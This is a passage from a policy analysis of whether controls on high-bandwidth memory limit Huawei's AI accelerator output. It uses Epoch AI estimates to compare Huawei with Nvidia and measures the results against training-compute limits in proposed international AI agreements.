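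Much of CXMT's growth is unrelated to the HBM rule. Hefei began funding the company eight years before the rule. CXMT was producing HBM2 at about the time the rule came out, so it must have started development well before then, and work on HBM3E began as early as 2024. But Chinese planners had reason to expect a cutoff, because Washington had restricted AI chips since 2022 and signalled the rule months ahead, so the dates don't settle whether the rule influenced CXMT's HBM work.

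CXMT's money for expansion comes mainly from the worldwide memory shortage. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and its operating margin was about 70%. Shipments grew only 11% from the previous quarter, while prices rose about 57%. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, notes that these profits give CXMT more resources for HBM. Its listing in Shanghai in July raised another 57.9 billion yuan, about $8.6 billion, but the prospectus did not mention HBM. Most of the planned spending was for production lines and better DRAM processes, which would help with HBM dies but which CXMT would want anyway.

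The controls have probably changed what CXMT makes more than how much it can make. Without them, it would still be a large and growing DRAM company, but it would have less reason to use its wafers for HBM while ordinary memory pays better. In the short term, this trade-off favors the governments imposing the controls, because CXMT's early output replaces only part of the foreign memory that China has lost. It becomes less favorable each year as CXMT's yield and capacity grow, and by 2028 the memory CXMT makes because of the controls could exceed what Chinese companies would have bought abroad.

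A backstop tied to certification would help CXMT less than an embargo does, if Chinese fabs had a real chance to qualify. Designers using certified fabs could go back to buying from South Korea, and CXMT would have to compete for them on price and speed. CXMT would keep a captive market only among customers of uncertified fabs.

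## How much uncertified computing power still gets through

The fourth premise is that too little computing power gets past the memory control to matter. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output can be used to test this, because it sorts the company's 1.5 million accelerators by their memory. Together, these accelerators have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is a small share of the world's new computing power, but more than enough to exceed the training limits in several proposed agreements.

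### How Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output

Epoch AI assumes that HBM is Huawei's scarcest part, so it estimates how much Huawei can get and how many chips that would supply. The stockpile and the memory smuggled in 2025 would be enough for 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. The figure of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably have no HBM, comes instead from Huawei's own shipping plan, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

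For chips with Chinese HBM, the calculation runs roughly like this:

chips = wafers × stacks per wafer × HBM yield × Huawei's share × packaging yield / stacks per chip

CXMT should be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 360,000 a year. Epoch AI adjusts for the gradual build-up and for the five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, which cuts the 360,000 wafers to an effective 90,000. At 500 dies per wafer and eight per stack, these would make 5.6 million stacks if every die worked. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth the size of CXMT's, so Huawei would get 4.8 million stacks from the two companies.

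With an HBM yield of 25% and a packaging yield of 80%, those would become 960,000 stacks in working chips. At four stacks per chip, that makes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, which is Epoch AI's figure. The figure is probably too high, given CXMT's trouble making usable HBM in the first half of the year.

Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. This match adds less support than it seems to, because half of the total, the 950PR figure, comes from Huawei's own plan. Huawei may fall short of that plan, and an error in the 950PR figure would matter more than any plausible error about smuggling.

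### The 2026 total by source of memory

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Both versions of the Ascend 950 do about 1,000 trillion, so each counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. Wccftech reports 800 trillion operations a second for the 910C, against 989 trillion for the H100, a ratio of 0.81. Epoch AI's total implies a ratio of 0.79, so it probably used nearly the same figure.

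| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Share of arithmetic | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 348,000 | 39% | 3.2 | 36% |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% | 4.0 | 25% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 4.0 | 8% |
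| Total | | 1.5 million | 888,000 | | | |

If Huawei had been unable to get any memory from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, even through stockpiling or smuggling, it could not have made its 910Cs or a quarter of its 950DTs. This would have cut the total arithmetic speed of the chips it made by 44%. The remaining chips, mostly 950PRs, would still have been equivalent to 500,000 H100s.

These figures assume that the chips perform to specification. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60% as well as an H100. Counting the 910C at that rate lowers the total to about 800,000. If the 950 series also fell short of its specifications by the same proportion, the total would be 660,000. Huawei's immature software could widen the shortfall, though nobody has published comparable measurements for the 950.

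### The same chips by memory bandwidth

Counting H100-equivalents leaves out most of the HBM shortage's effect on Huawei. A 950PR counts as much as a 950DT, even though it has only 40% of the bandwidth. If the year's total is measured by bandwidth instead, the share from chips without HBM falls from 43% to 31%, and the share from chips with Chinese HBM rises from 14% to 25%.

If Huawei had been able to put HBM in all 750,000 of its 950PRs, it would have gained no H100-equivalents, but it would have added 1.8 million TB/s of bandwidth, raising the whole fleet's total by nearly half. The control has therefore reduced Huawei's capacity for long conversations and reinforcement learning considerably, but its capacity for pretraining much less.

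The fleet as a whole has enough memory bandwidth for its arithmetic. Its 3.9 million TB/s equals the bandwidth of 1.15 million H100s, so Huawei's output in H100 equivalents is about 30% larger by bandwidth than by arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's output is between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and just under 4% by arithmetic.

### Output in 2028 and 2030

Most of the old stockpile will be gone by 2027, so later output depends on how much HBM CXMT and XMC can make, how much smugglers can bring in, and how many chips Huawei builds without it. Epoch AI's main projection includes only the Chinese-made HBM. In that projection, output rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, when Nvidia's output could be nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times as large.

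A million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM alone would be more than Huawei made from all sources in 2026. Chips without HBM could add many more. Huawei's 960PR is due in 2027. If it, like the 950PR, uses no HBM, and if it doubles the 950PR's arithmetic speed, as Huawei promises for each generation in its roadmap, then 750,000 of them would add roughly another 750,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling would have to grow enormously to change how Huawei compares with Nvidia. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, and its output reaches 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At the price a broker quoted in November 2026, the same memory would cost more than $400 billion.

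The projection for 2030 is much rougher. It uses Epoch AI's generous case for Chinese memory, with 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications nobody outside the company knows, and that this chip continues the pattern of doubling. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or perhaps 3 to 4.5 million chips. Its 2030 output would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

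### Why the gap shifts from memory to chip performance

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM into the amount of usable memory each company has and what each gets out of a gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the total gap:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic speed per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic speed | about 200× | about 100× |
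| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

China's HBM output grows quickly from almost nothing, so the memory gap narrows, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density through 2030 unless it gets better lithography machines. Nvidia also plans to stack logic dies in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an Ascend chip.

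Huawei's design choices add to the effect. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT will have 288 GB of memory. This is three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, but arithmetic speed should only double, so the same amount of HBM would provide a third less total arithmetic speed in 960DTs. Each chip would also get 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times as much as the earlier chip. Huawei could get more arithmetic speed from the same HBM by giving each chip less memory, but it would then need more logic wafers from SMIC.

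Huawei could still be short of memory in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits the number of chips, and treats its projections as upper bounds because packaging or logic could run out first. Huawei's plans for 2027 also suggest a continuing shortage. According to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, the company cut its largest Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attribute to limited production capacity and HBM supply. Huawei's Xu admitted that the company could hardly meet demand within China.

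A backstop would still reduce Huawei's output in 2028, because Huawei could build more accelerators if it had more foreign HBM. But foreign memory would matter less each year as Chinese memory replaced it. Once SMIC's wafers, rather than HBM, limited production, keeping foreign stacks out of China would hardly reduce the number of accelerators.

### A small share of the world's computing power

Measured by share, the control looks successful and should continue to for several years. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Anyone who mainly wants certified developers to stay well ahead could reasonably accept that share. With 25 times as much new computing power, those developers should reach any given capability first and have time to prepare defences against it.

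The 4% share is less reassuring if one developer can gather most of the uncertified chips, because Nvidia's output is divided among many competing companies. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Huawei's 2026 output would fill nearly three of them. If a government gave all of that output to one laboratory, its project would be much closer to the leading companies than one would expect from the 4% share.

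The comparison also depends on Nvidia's continued growth, which some proposed agreements would stop. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would cap chip production. If a cap held Nvidia at its 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's optimistic figures for Huawei in 2030 would be 52–78% of that. Other companies' compliance would therefore make the same Huawei output large relative to Nvidia's instead of minor.

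*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains the draft treaty, rejects the relative standard for its own purposes. It argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The argument is about existing chips, but it applies equally to new ones from an uncertified fab. If a certain amount of computation is enough to train a dangerous system, that system is just as dangerous however much computing power exists elsewhere.

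### Limits in proposed agreements

An absolute limit usually sets the most operations that a developer may use to train one model. The number of operations in a training run is:

operations = H100-equivalents × 989 trillion per second × utilisation × seconds

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM alone are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses), they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days.

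Koopmanschap and Barten collect limits on training compute from four proposals. The draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷. For each limit, the table shows how long 120,000 H100-equivalents would take to reach it, how many H100-equivalents could reach it in a year, and how many HBM stacks those H100-equivalents would contain if Ascend 950DTs supplied the computing power.

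| Proposal | Prohibited above (operations) | Time for 120,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Stacks in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 6 hours | 80 | 640 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 2.4 days | 800 | 6,400 |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 8 months | 80,000 | 640,000 |

No control on memory could enforce the draft treaty's limit by itself, because the 640 stacks needed to reach it in a year would fit in a suitcase. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, the control would have to keep leaks below 6,400 stacks. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied about 320,000 stacks for Huawei's chips in 2026, 50 times that number. If the limit were 10²⁷, the control might work against smuggling, since 320,000 stacks are only half of what a developer would need to reach the limit in a year. But the Chinese stacks would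 be enough without any smuggling. The 750,000 chips without HBM could also reach 10²⁷ operations in under three months on paper, and their slow memory matters less in pretraining than in other kinds of training.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose limiting a cluster's speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second respectively. That is about the speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of all 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would exceed both limits. Ansari notes that a former US executive order also used 10²⁰, but only to decide which large clusters cloud providers had to report.

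Forty percent utilisation is probably optimistic for Huawei's chips, given that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them. But if the software works at all, poor utilisation only makes a run longer. At 10%, the 120,000 H100-equivalents would take four months instead of one to perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If CXMT supplied only half as much HBM as Epoch AI estimates, the run would take eight months, still well within the two years that the draft treaty's drafters had in mind when they limited cluster size.

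Whether a model of that size would be dangerous is much less certain. The draft treaty's paper says that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous capabilities, so it sets a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, already exceeds that limit and has been freely available since early 2025. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be 30 times as large as DeepSeek-R1's, but only a twenty-fifth of the 3 × 10²⁷ that Epoch AI thought a gigawatt data centre could manage at the end of 2025.

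The effect of a fixed limit also changes over time. Ansari reports that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations falls further behind the leaders each year. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, by a factor of three per year according to the draft treaty's paper. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a memory control would have to become 27 times as strict to keep it out of reach. The treaty would restrict AI research partly to prevent this.

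Limits on training also aren't a good measure of how widely someone can use a finished model. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, one 950DT could serve 125 users at up to 55 tokens a second each. On the same simplified assumptions, 240,000 of them could hold 30 million conversations at once. Even a tenth of that would not be negligible to anyone worried about AI systems doing harmful work on a large scale.

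### Whether scattered chips could work together

All these figures assume that one developer controls the chips. In practice, Huawei sells to many customers, most of whom will use their chips to serve their own users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the country's computing power from demand, assumes a single training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same size as the one in the example above. That cluster would leave at least 430,000 H100-equivalents for running models.

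China's existing chips, made before any mandate, would also lack the required features, and a condition on future memory sales can't affect them. ChinaTalk reports that two separate estimates put the national stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it is confident only of the order of magnitude. Huawei's 2026 output would add about a third to that.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of combining chips in different places. One company can link its own data centres, or many owners can pool their chips over the internet. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. Newer methods let each site work alone and exchange updates only occasionally. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained a model across distant sites at about the same speed as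 in one place, whereas an ordinary method was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

Distance is therefore a modest obstacle for a company with a few large data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Some computation is wasted because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. A developer with 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation for the same result.

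Pooling chips from thousands of owners is harder, mainly because somebody has to persuade the owners to take part. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models. The gap is closing, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that small separate clusters could exceed low limits on computation cheaply, but that reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost far more and is very uncertain.

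A government would have less need to persuade its companies to lend their chips, because it could order them to. It could also buy a year's production from Huawei and put it in a few large data centres. Inspectors would probably notice these, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. But a country that had openly refused to certify its fab would have little reason to hide the data centres.
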